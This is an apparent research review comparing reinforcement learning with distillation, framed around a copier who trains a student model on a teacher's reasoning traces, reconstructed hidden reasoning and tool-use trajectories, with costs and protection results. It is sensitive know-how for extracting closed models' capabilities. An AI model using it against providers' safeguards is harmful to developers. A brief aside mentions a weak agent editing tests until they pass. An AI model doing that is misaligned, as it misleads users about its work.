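*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that falling pass@256 is weak evidence that RL taught nothing. If a problem's success rate is $p$, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. One success in eight training attempts suggests a $p$ of about 1/8, which already makes pass@256 practically 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it concentrates the model on fewer kinds of solution, which can hurt performance on other problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

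Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during this training, though a larger number went from solved to unsolved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the hard benchmarks. This is stronger evidence that training adds new ability than the totals are that it doesn't. But the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems on rare attempts, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

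The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to checkpoints from the middle of pre-training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school word problems. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues also skipped fine-tuning for mathematics and still saw coverage narrow.

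A more promising explanation is that RL can combine skills a model already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after RL at up to 512 attempts. If the model had learned the component skills beforehand, the RL-trained version's lead grew with more attempts. If it had instead memorised the combined task, the version without RL caught up by 32 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) adds a condition, based on tests of three small models. Even models that performed every component reliably failed to improve under RL if they never produced a complete solution in training. A modest number of worked examples combining the components was enough for RL to start producing improvement.

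Long tasks give the most room for this. An agent that picks an acceptable action 90% of the time will get through 50 steps without a mistake about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it will do so 60% of the time. The first agent's user would say that it can't do the task, even though each step was well within its ability.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents before and after RL on coding, tool calls, database queries and a small grid game. The RL-trained agents led at every number of attempts tested. Better single actions hardly explain this lead, because when faced with the same situation as the base model, the RL-trained agent chose the better action in only 46.8% of the coding cases and 42.8% of the game cases. After a deliberate error, it chose the better action in 67.3% of the coding cases and 65.7% of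 the game cases. From those positions, it went on to finish 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The advantage shrank or reversed when the agents had only a few turns, as one would expect if RL mainly taught them to recover from errors.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test that is more direct but small. Each agent had 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that require two searches, the second of which depends on the result of the first. The RL-trained agent solved 81, the starting model 77, and a version with supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions 73. The RL-trained agent solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that it solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, and RL produced no change on mathematics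 without tools. The lead over supervised fine-tuning is harder to attribute to chance, since the RL-trained agent solved nine questions that the fine-tuned agent missed and missed only one that it solved. But the fine-tuned agent had imitated 200 trajectories built from the dataset's annotations, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of imitating a strong teacher.

Even in agent work, most low-level skills seem to predate RL. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 such skills in command-line agents. Skills that were rare before RL stayed rare afterwards, and RL mainly changed how the agents selected and combined skills.

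RL can sometimes find something new. *bits per sample* largely accepts the "brings out" view but cites AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised professional Go players, as an exception. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself, which kept its success rate near one half, and used a great deal of compute for its time. For language models, the evidence best fits a middle position, in which RL on short problems mostly makes existing solutions reliable, while RL on long problems can combine steps the base model can already take into sequences it would almost never complete.

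### What this means for a copier

If the ability is latent in the base model, the developer's asset is the result of a compute-intensive search. The developer has found which of the many things the model could write are correct and made them the usual output. The asset is just as valuable whether a success rate of 1 in 1,000 counts as having the ability or lacking it, because the copier saves the same 10 million tokens. Qu similarly distinguishes between a solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts and one that turns up once in five, which are both latent but pose very different search problems.

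The copier may also gain some of what the teacher learned in pre-training. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts, unlike the RL-trained one. They take this as a sign that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that distillation raised pass@k at high k while RL did more for pass@1. However, R1's base model is many times larger than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so some of what the distilled model gained may come from R1's pre-training and not its RL. In practice the source doesn't matter to a copier, because the teacher's post-training puts skills from both stages into text that a student can learn from.

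The number of traces a copier needs depends on its own base model. If that model already has the component skills, Qu's results suggest that a small set of complete solutions may be enough to start RL, after which the copier can generate its own. If the model lacks those skills, Qu recommends teaching them first through mid-training, fine-tuning or distillation, which probably takes much more text.

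The asset matters most where correct answers are hard to check. In competition mathematics or in code with good tests, a copier with a strong open base model can run the search itself, and a teacher saves it compute and time. A legal memo or a research plan has no answer key. The copier could still sample a thousand drafts from its base model, but it would have no reliable way to find a good one. Karan and Du's method needs no checker, but on a test of general helpfulness it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's win rate against a reference model from 1.61 to only 2.88 percent. The developer's graders and paid experts have already assessed the teacher's text. But the copier can't check that text either, so it also copies the teacher's errors.

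### Where base-model text is worth more

Base-model text is more varied. The same base models that solved fewer problems than their RL-trained versions on the first attempt solved more over hundreds of attempts, because they tried a wider range of approaches. Karan and Du also found that the RL-trained model's solutions clustered tightly around the ones most likely under the base model, while the base model's own solutions were much more spread out. A copier could use this variety to collect several distinct solutions to one problem, or realistic wrong answers for training a grader.

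Base-model text is also more varied than post-trained text. A base model can continue a forum quarrel, a badly written bug report or meeting minutes, because its pre-training data contains all of them. A post-trained assistant tends to answer in one helpful voice. This variety would make base-model text better material for simulated users or for broad pre-training data. But most of it imitates documents that the copier can collect for itself, and the imitation may get facts wrong that the originals contain. Base-model text from a frontier developer would be hard to replace mainly where it reflects private data or the greater knowledge of a very large model.

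Copiers can seldom choose between base-model and post-trained text from a frontier model, because providers rarely sell access to their base models. Almost all the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer through their APIs are post-trained. A copier that wants base-model text can download an open base model such as Qwen's, which also gives it the token probabilities that Karan and Du's method requires.

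## Experiments with reasoning traces

Student models trained on a teacher's reasoning traces usually solve more hard mathematics problems than those trained on its answers alone. How much this benefits a copier depends on what it does next. In small experiments from 2026, students that went on to RL did about as well on the harder tests with reconstructed traces as with real ones, and students with a strong base model gained little from either kind of trace.

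### DeepSeek-R1 and s1

DeepSeek published the best-known early comparison of RL and distillation in January 2025. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with RL for more than 10,000 steps, and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples it had generated for R1. On AIME 2024 the RL-trained copy scored 47.0% and the distilled copy 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%. DeepSeek concluded that a smaller model gains more from a strong teacher than from its own large-scale RL, which needs far more compute and may still not match distillation.

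That conclusion was soon out of date, at least in treating the two methods as alternatives. In March 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, and reported 79.5% on AIME 2024. The team had started RL from a "cold-start" checkpoint, a model that had already had some initial fine-tuning. A copier can likewise fine-tune a model first and then apply RL.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1* (2025) how few traces a strong student model may need. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from a Google model whose API still displayed its reasoning at the time, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Qwen's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they made it think for longer during the test. Training on all 59,000 traces they had gathered gave 53.3%, which is one more correct answer out of 30 than the 1,000 gave. The choice of traces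 mattered more than the number, since 1,000 chosen at random gave only 36.7%.

The student model in *s1* was already strong in mathematics, and a weaker model gains much less from so little text. Javaheri and colleagues used their own teacher model to answer the *s1* questions and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on the results. After training, the smaller model scored 35.0% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, down from 35.6%.

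### Traces against answers alone

Neither early study included a student trained on the same teacher's answers without the traces. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, made that comparison with two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each student trained on 10,000 problems from OpenThoughts, a public collection of mathematics, science, code and logic problems. One teacher, R1, shows its reasoning, so they could use its real traces. They tested the students on MATH500, LiveCodeBench and JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, ran a similar comparison with the open model Qwen3-14B as the teacher.

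| Student, teacher and test | Untrained | Answers only | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, R1, MATH500 | 71.2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 7B, R1, JEEBench | 28.3 | 21.6 | 24.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen 7B, R1, LiveCodeBench | 28.9 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 33.2 |
| Llama 8B, R1, MATH500 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama 8B, R1, JEEBench | 16.6 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 8B, R1, LiveCodeBench | 13.1 | 9.6 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
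| Qwen 7B, Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 71.0 | 25.5 | 69.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 7B, Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, Qwen3-14B, LiveCodeBench | 15.8 | 17.6 | 18.3 | 14.7 |

All figures are percentages. The first six rows come from Zhang and colleagues, whose summary condition also included the answers, and the last three from Lu and colleagues.

Training on full traces worked better than training on answers alone in eight of the nine rows, but the gain over an untrained student was much less consistent. Qwen hardly improved on MATH500 with either teacher, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers had already optimised it for that test. It gained most on harder problems. On AIME 2025 it solved about three more of the 30 problems.

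Traces did not consistently help with code. Llama did worse on LiveCodeBench after any training on R1's text, and Lu and colleagues' student did better with answers than with traces. Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the mathematical style of the reasoning and what the test requires. In another run, they gave Llama bare answers for the coding problems and kept reasoning for the rest. Its score on HumanEval+, which asks for short functions, rose from 20.7% to 51.2%, perhaps because a short function already contains most of what a student needs to learn from it. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 10.0% to 5.3%.

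Training on answers alone often left the student worse than no training at all, so the gap between students trained on traces and those trained on answers is hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already writes out its working before it answers, and fine-tuning on terse answers probably teaches it to skip that step. The gap therefore includes both the harm from training on answers and the benefit of training on traces.

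The main result from Zhang and colleagues also compares reasoning traces with training that made the students worse. They also used GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model that hides its reasoning, as a teacher, and trained students on reconstructed traces, which are text standing in for the hidden reasoning. Qwen scored 76.0% on MATH500 with these traces, compared with 68.4% for answer-only training. But the untrained model scored 71.2%, so 4.8 points of the 7.6-point difference are gain and the other 2.8 are damage from answer-only training. Llama scored 52.4% with the traces, compared with 16.4% when it trained on summaries and answers. The untrained model scored 42.1%, so only 10.3 points of the 36-point difference are gain.

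Some of the damage may be a change in how the model formats its answers rather than a loss of ability. Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 28.9% to 0.8% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers, but only to 25.4% after training on R1's. Since 10,000 answers seem unlikely to erase a model's ability to program, Qwen probably stopped presenting its code in the form the test expects.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-5.4 mini, because R1 contributed to the reconstructed traces too. R1's real traces alone took Llama to 59.6% on MATH500, well above 52.4%. A version that used a much weaker open model instead of R1 gives better evidence that GPT-5.4 mini's visible outputs were useful. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench with the reconstructed traces and 19.7% with the weak model's own, but Llama scored about the same on MATH500 with both, at 48.3% and 48.8%.

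Zhang and colleagues paid only $173.28 for 10,000 responses. Training on more responses improved Qwen's score on MATH500, from 67.0% with 5,000 responses, which was below its score before the training, to 80.8% with 15,000.

### Distillation, RL and both

None of these students was trained further after fine-tuning, but a serious copier would probably continue. Javaheri and colleagues trained eight base models once with RL and once by distillation, using the same mathematics questions for both. The teacher was usually Qwen2.5-14B after RL. They also ran RL after distillation on five students of at most 3 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on GSM8K, Minerva and MATH500.

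| Base model | Untrained | Distilled | RL | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not run |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
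| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not run |

RL beat distillation for seven of the eight models, even though an RL attempt supplies at most one bit of information and a trace supplies a target for every token. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tends to answer questions by writing Python code and then making up the output, because it can't run anything. This often gives the right answer, so RL reinforced the habit. The teacher's traces contained no such code, and distillation removed the habit. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its RL-trained counterpart at every number of attempts, but they used this base model, so their finding may not hold for other models.

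The comparison used the same questions for both methods but different amounts of compute. Distillation made one pass over one trace per question, whereas RL makes many attempts at each question. However, extra traces per question or extra passes over the data didn't close the gap for the smallest student, and slightly lowered its score.

This is the opposite of DeepSeek's result, probably in large part because the tests differed in difficulty. Javaheri and colleagues also compared two finished versions of Qwen2.5-32B: DAPO, which had been through a strong RL run, and DeepSeek's distilled model. DAPO led by 93.6% to 91.4% on the same three tests. But *DAPO* (Qiying Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 50% on AIME 2024, far below the distilled model's 72.6%. Javaheri and colleagues also cut off every response at 2,048 tokens, which puts a model that has learned R1's long style of reasoning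 at a disadvantage. RL may be the better single method for problems near the student's level, while learning from a strong teacher may still help more on hard ones.

Distillation followed by RL gave the best average for all five models. It beat RL alone by 6 to 7 points for Llama and Gemma, but by only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen models. In later experiments, the Qwen students performed the same after RL whether they had first trained on full traces, reconstructed traces or none. Javaheri and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5 models can improve under RL even when the rewards are spurious, which makes them poor subjects for this kind of test. Qwen's pre-training data may also have already supplied much of what the traces would have added. If so, a copier that starts from such a base model has less to gain from anyone's traces, at least on problems this easy.

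### Mode-covering and mode-seeking training

Javaheri and colleagues explain these results by the different ways in which the two methods penalise mistakes. With enough teacher responses, the distillation loss has the same gradient as the forward KL divergence,

$$D(P_T\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_y P_T(y)\,\log\frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over complete responses. A term becomes very large if the teacher often gives a response that the student almost never gives. The student therefore has to spread its probability over everything the teacher does, and so the loss is called mode-covering.

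RL maximises the average reward, often with a bonus for variety: $\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[r(y)]+\beta H(P_S)$. Here $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $H$ is the entropy of the student's responses and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Now imagine an ideal teacher with $P^*(y)\propto e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which favours all correct responses equally. Then

$$D(P_S\,\|\,P^*)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[r(y)]+\beta H(P_S)\Big)+\text{constant}$$

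so maximising the reward and bonus is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the ideal teacher. This divergence is large when the student gives responses that the teacher would avoid. It costs the student little to ignore one of several good methods, which makes the training mode-seeking.

Suppose a teacher model solves a type of problem by method A or method B, each 49.5% of the time, and uses a faulty method C the remaining 1% of the time. A small student model can't match this distribution exactly and can only approximate it in one of two ways.

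| | A | B | C (faulty) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Concentrated student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward divergence favours the spread-out student, while the reverse divergence favours the concentrated one. If both A and B give the right answer, the spread-out student is right 70% of the time and the concentrated student 99%. But on a harder problem that only B can solve, the spread-out student has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, while the concentrated student has about a 10% chance.

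The measured pass@k curves have the same general shape, with RL ahead on the first attempt and distillation at high k. RL after distillation can then reinforce solutions that the student would otherwise almost never produce. Javaheri and colleagues call the explanation for the pass@k pattern speculative.

### Full traces and reconstructed ones

If traces help mainly by giving a model useful methods that later RL can reinforce, approximate traces may work about as well as real ones. Javaheri and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, using a teacher whose real traces they had. Averaged over Minerva and MATH500, the student scored 13.1% after training on the teacher's full traces and 10.4% after training on traces reconstructed from summaries. After RL, the scores were 21.5% and 21.8%, compared with 16.1% for RL alone.

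The gap did not close on GSM8K. After RL, the student trained on full traces reached 48.7%, while the one trained on reconstructed traces reached 36.7%, below the 40.7% from RL alone. A second round of distillation and RL on harder questions removed this deficit, but a gap of two to three points then appeared on Minerva and MATH500. Reconstructed traces seem to be less useful than full ones, and the difference may matter more as training continues.

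They also used three commercial models as teachers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They could compare real and reconstructed traces for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini because hidden reasoning traces from some commercial models were recoverable in mid-2026, as Javaheri and colleagues report. On the harder tests, the students again reached similar levels after RL.

More surprisingly, the much stronger commercial teachers were no better than a small open one for a weak student on easy questions. After training on full traces and then RL, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 28.8% on the three tests with GPT-5 mini's traces, 29.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and 30.5% with those from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-14B.

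These experiments give little evidence about a copier training a large model on hard problems. All the students that went through RL had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the questions were mathematical. The traces were also short. Half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 175 tokens or fewer, which leaves little for a summary to omit. A trace of tens of thousands of tokens probably contains intermediate results and failed approaches that no summary preserves. Javaheri and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to larger models and to agent work, but they haven't tested either.

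### Anthropic's own measurement

Anthropic tested what hiding its models' reasoning achieves and described the results in section 5.1.1 of its August 2026 Risk Report. The report's definition of a distillation attack covers "systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" of any kind, not just reasoning (quoted in full in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*). An attack counts as successful only if the copier obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and its model really improves on agentic tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

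Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from production. Its protections summarise the reasoning and shorten the text the model writes between tool calls. With these protections on, the fine-tuned models gained clearly less in agentic coding and cyber-offence, but the results in biology were mixed. This is the only one of these tests that used agent work and a frontier developer's own transcripts, so it is closer to real copying than a test of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions. However, ai.rud.is gives no figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its protections work. The Risk Report itself describes them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

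Javaheri and colleagues cite the same section as an example of an evaluation that stops before RL. In their open-teacher experiment, students with reconstructed traces also looked clearly worse before RL, but most of the difference on the harder tests later disappeared. It is unclear whether the same would happen in agentic coding, because RL on long tasks is much more expensive and a student may need better traces before it succeeds often enough to learn.

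### What makes a trace useful

Whether a training trace ends in the correct answer seems to matter little. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long traces, which raised its AIME 2024 score by 40 points to 56.7%. Training only on traces that ended in a wrong answer lowered accuracy by just 3.2 points. Removing typical reasoning words also did little harm. But accuracy fell substantially when they shuffled or deleted steps, so that one step no longer followed from the last. They concluded that student models learn from the structure of a trace much more than from the content of individual steps.

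The *s1* results are consistent with this, since only a little over half of its 1,000 traces reached the correct answer. Javaheri and colleagues also found little benefit from filtering out wrong answers. Filtering raised the average by less than a point for two students, and a third student scored far lower with the filtered traces. A trace with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of sound steps, and the hardest problems, where the teacher often fails, may produce the most varied reasoning.

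But Li and colleagues' student had 32 billion parameters and had already learned most of the mathematics. It needed to learn to organise a long attempt, such as when to check a result or abandon an approach. A student that has learned less mathematics has to get the steps themselves from the teacher. In the experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, the benefit of reconstructed traces disappeared when Javaheri and colleagues withheld the teacher's information and kept everything else the same. Summaries alone didn't help after RL either. This student apparently needed both the teacher's content and a full solution written around it.

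A reasoning trace can be coherent and reach the right answer but still teach badly. Ma and colleagues rewrote traces from a 7-billion-parameter teacher to make them bad training material while keeping the text coherent and the final answers correct. Students with 1 to 3 billion parameters lost up to 61.3% of accuracy compared with students trained on the original traces, and some scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a larger set of competition problems. The rewritten traces had more correct answers than the originals because the rewriting model fixed some of the teacher's mistakes. Paraphrasing the damaged traces made the students even worse, which Ma and colleagues attribute to further loss of structure.

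Their students did not go through RL afterwards, and Javaheri and colleagues found that this step can make a large difference. They used a different technique, which degrades the teacher's text as the teacher generates it. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 38.0% after training on clean traces and 30.7% after moderately degraded ones, but subsequent RL brought both averages to about 41%. RL alone gave 40.3%, so even clean traces added little to this student's final score. Llama-3.2-3B gained more from clean traces, and the harm from degraded ones lasted through RL. It averaged 27.9% after clean traces and RL, 24.3% after RL alone, and 21.4% after moderately degraded traces and RL.

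Longer reasoning traces help mainly when the problem needs them. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student model on the 1,000 longest traces, and it scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, no better than a student trained on a random 1,000. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 59.6%, against 52.0% for the student trained on the random traces. Javaheri and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason at maximum effort, which raised the median trace from 175 to 430 tokens. Their student improved only marginally, and the API bill was about 2.6 times as high.

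Long traces can also be too difficult for a small student to learn from. Yuetai Li and colleagues found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) that models with up to 3 billion parameters often learned more from short, simple reasoning or from a smaller teacher. Training on a mixture of long and short traces worked better still, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored more than 8 points higher on MATH with the mixture than with long traces alone.

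The teacher comparisons by Javaheri and colleagues appear to show the same effect in an extreme form. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 80.4% after learning from an RL-trained model of its own size and 80.1% after learning from a 14-billion-parameter teacher of the same kind. When the teacher was Qwen3-14B, a newer model that reasons at length, the student averaged 54.4%, below its untrained score of 70.0%. The loss was concentrated in the harder problems, with the student still scoring 83.5% on GSM8K but only 38.2% on MATH500. The limit of 2,048 tokens per response is a likely cause, because a student that has learned to write long traces would often run out of space before it reached an answer. Lu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of the same model on Qwen3-14B's traces, and it scored 70.3% on MATH500, almost the same as before training. The 54.4% average may therefore overstate the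 harm from Qwen3-14B's traces, but a copier that trains on them still has to pay for longer responses whenever it runs its model.

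## Experiments with tool-use records

Training on records of an agent's tool use has improved student models by larger margins than training on reasoning traces has in mathematics. One open model's score rose from 22% to 64% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, each with tests to check whether a fix works. But much of the benefit seems to depend on records that include the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and the gains carry over only partly to tools the student has not seen.

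### One repair, step by step

The hypothetical `median()` bug shows what a trajectory contains. Suppose the agent has a tool that runs shell commands and another that edits files. It doesn't know where the function is, so it chooses the shell and writes the call `grep -rn "def median" .`, which searches every file for the definition. The user's laptop runs the command and returns `./stats.py:41:def median(values):`. The agent asks for the next few lines and finds that the function sorts the values and returns the one at position `len(values) // 2`. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 this gives 3 instead of 2.5.

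The agent edits the file so that lists of even length return the average of the two middle values, then runs the tests. They fail with `TypeError: list indices must be integers or slices, not float`, because the agent wrote `/` where Python needs `//` to get a whole number. The agent reads the message, corrects the operator and reruns the tests, whereas a weak agent might run the same tests again without fixing the code, or edit the tests until they pass. After the correction, all the tests pass and the request is complete, so the agent stops calling tools and reports the fix in two sentences.

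A student trained on this record normally learns to reproduce only what the teacher wrote, which is the reasoning, the calls and the final report. If the request is $x$, the agent's turns are $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and the tool results are $o_1, \dots, o_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_S\left(a_t \mid x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}\right)$$

where each log-probability is itself a sum over the tokens of $a_t$. The tool results appear only as context. The student reads the `TypeError` before it has to predict the corrected operator, but it never has to predict the `TypeError`. *AgentTune* (2026), which presents software for training agents, uses the same rule for distillation.

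The usual reason for leaving out tool results is that the student would learn to invent them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that an agent trained to predict web pages or search results may write what it expects a tool to return instead of calling the tool. The loss keeps falling while this happens, so the developer gets no warning. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) argues for including the results, since predicting them requires the student to anticipate what a command will do. For example, a student that could foresee that `/` would cause the `TypeError` would probably not have written it.

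### Training on a stronger agent's trajectories

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built 2,438 repair tasks with working tests and collected 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models they trained on these trajectories fixed more bugs and got stuck less often. The 7-billion-parameter model repeated the same action three times in a row in 39.6% of its runs before training and 21.0% after. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, used ten times as many trajectories, which they collected by planting artificial bugs in 128 real projects and having Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair them.

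Both teams trained students only to repair software. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) covered many kinds of tool in *TOUCAN*. They recorded 1.5 million trajectories on nearly 500 servers that offer tools such as web search. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. They trained students on 119,300 of these trajectories and tested the students on BFCL V3, which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments.

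Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had used a more artificial version of this approach for its Kimi K2 model, one of the three teachers for *TOUCAN*. According to K2's technical report, the company gathered more than 3,000 real MCP tools and used models to generate over 20,000 others. Models also simulated the users and the tools' replies, and a judge model kept only the trajectories that met a rubric. K2 was also trained with RL, so its benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of this data.

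In the table below, the two highest scores on SWE-bench Verified come from 2026 studies that trained students on the output of open-weight teachers. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) used models of the Chinese GLM family as teachers, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four teachers on command-line work and tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

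| Study | Teacher | Trajectories | Student | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| Yang, Lieret and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8 | 40.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B | 119,300 | Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL V3 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
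| Xu and colleagues | The same | 119,300 | Qwen2.5-32B | BFCL V3 | 61.7 | 70.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4 | 49.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71,498 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0 | 64.0 |
| Yang, Tao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8,100 | Qwen3-32B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | about 3.5 | 20.6 |

All scores are percentages. The SWE-bench rows aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different agent software and set different limits on how much text the models could read. Shen and colleagues raised their own model's score from 49.5% to 54.2% just by doubling that limit.

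Even so, students have come closer to their teachers. The *SWE-smith* student reached about 69% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, and Zhao and colleagues' student reached about 88% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Having more training tasks explains only part of this. When Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 solve the much smaller set of SWE-Gym tasks, the same student still scored 54.8%. Most of the gain over the 2024 result therefore seems to come from a better teacher, a better student and more attempts per task.

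### What the student needs from the record

The two students with the highest SWE-bench Verified scores in the table learned from teachers whose reasoning is visible. Shen and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-32B on 4,200 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, once with the reasoning and once with only the tool calls. The model scored 41.0% when trained with the reasoning and 23.0% when trained on only the calls, slightly below the 24.4% that Qwen3-32B scored before this training. So the student gained nothing on this test from the tool calls alone, which are the part a closed provider can't hide. This fits Anthropic's own test, in which its protections reduced students' gains in agentic coding.

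This probably understates what a copier could get from a closed model. Removing all the reasoning teaches the student to act without thinking, much as answer-only training did in mathematics. Real copiers may also have summaries or short remarks between tool calls. The *SWE-smith* student learned a great deal from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose recorded turns each paired a short thought with an action.

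A weaker agent can be a better teacher. Yang, Tao and colleagues took 8,100 trajectories from each of their four teachers, all on tasks that every teacher had solved. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 39.3%, yet Qwen3-32B scored 15.5% after training on Claude's trajectories and 20.6% after training on DeepSeek's. Claude took 3.8 turns per task on average and DeepSeek took 7.3, partly because DeepSeek looked at files more often before changing them and checked the outcome afterwards. When the researchers excluded these inspection turns from the loss, the student trained on DeepSeek's trajectories scored 13.8%.

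Twice as many turns also means more training material, so the comparison isn't quite fair to Claude. But length alone can't account for the gap, since the student learned slightly less from DeepSeek's longest successful runs than from its shortest ones on the same tasks. When the researchers removed equal numbers of turns, removing inspections that supported a later action lowered the student's score by 3.4 points, while removing random turns lowered it by 1.5. An efficient frontier agent may do more of its checking internally, where an imitator can't see it.

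*FailForge* (2026) notes that most training pipelines keep only the trajectories that pass the tests. The evidence that this helps is weak. Shen and colleagues compared trajectories at four levels of verification, including no verification, and found no significant difference with up to 7,400 examples. They had only three runs per condition, so they could have missed a modest effect. Qwen3-32B scored 16.1% after Yang, Tao and colleagues trained it on 2,500 trajectories in which DeepSeek had failed, about the same as after training on 8,100 of Claude's successes. The 8-billion-parameter student scored only 3.5% after training on failures, compared with 10.5% after training on DeepSeek's successes.

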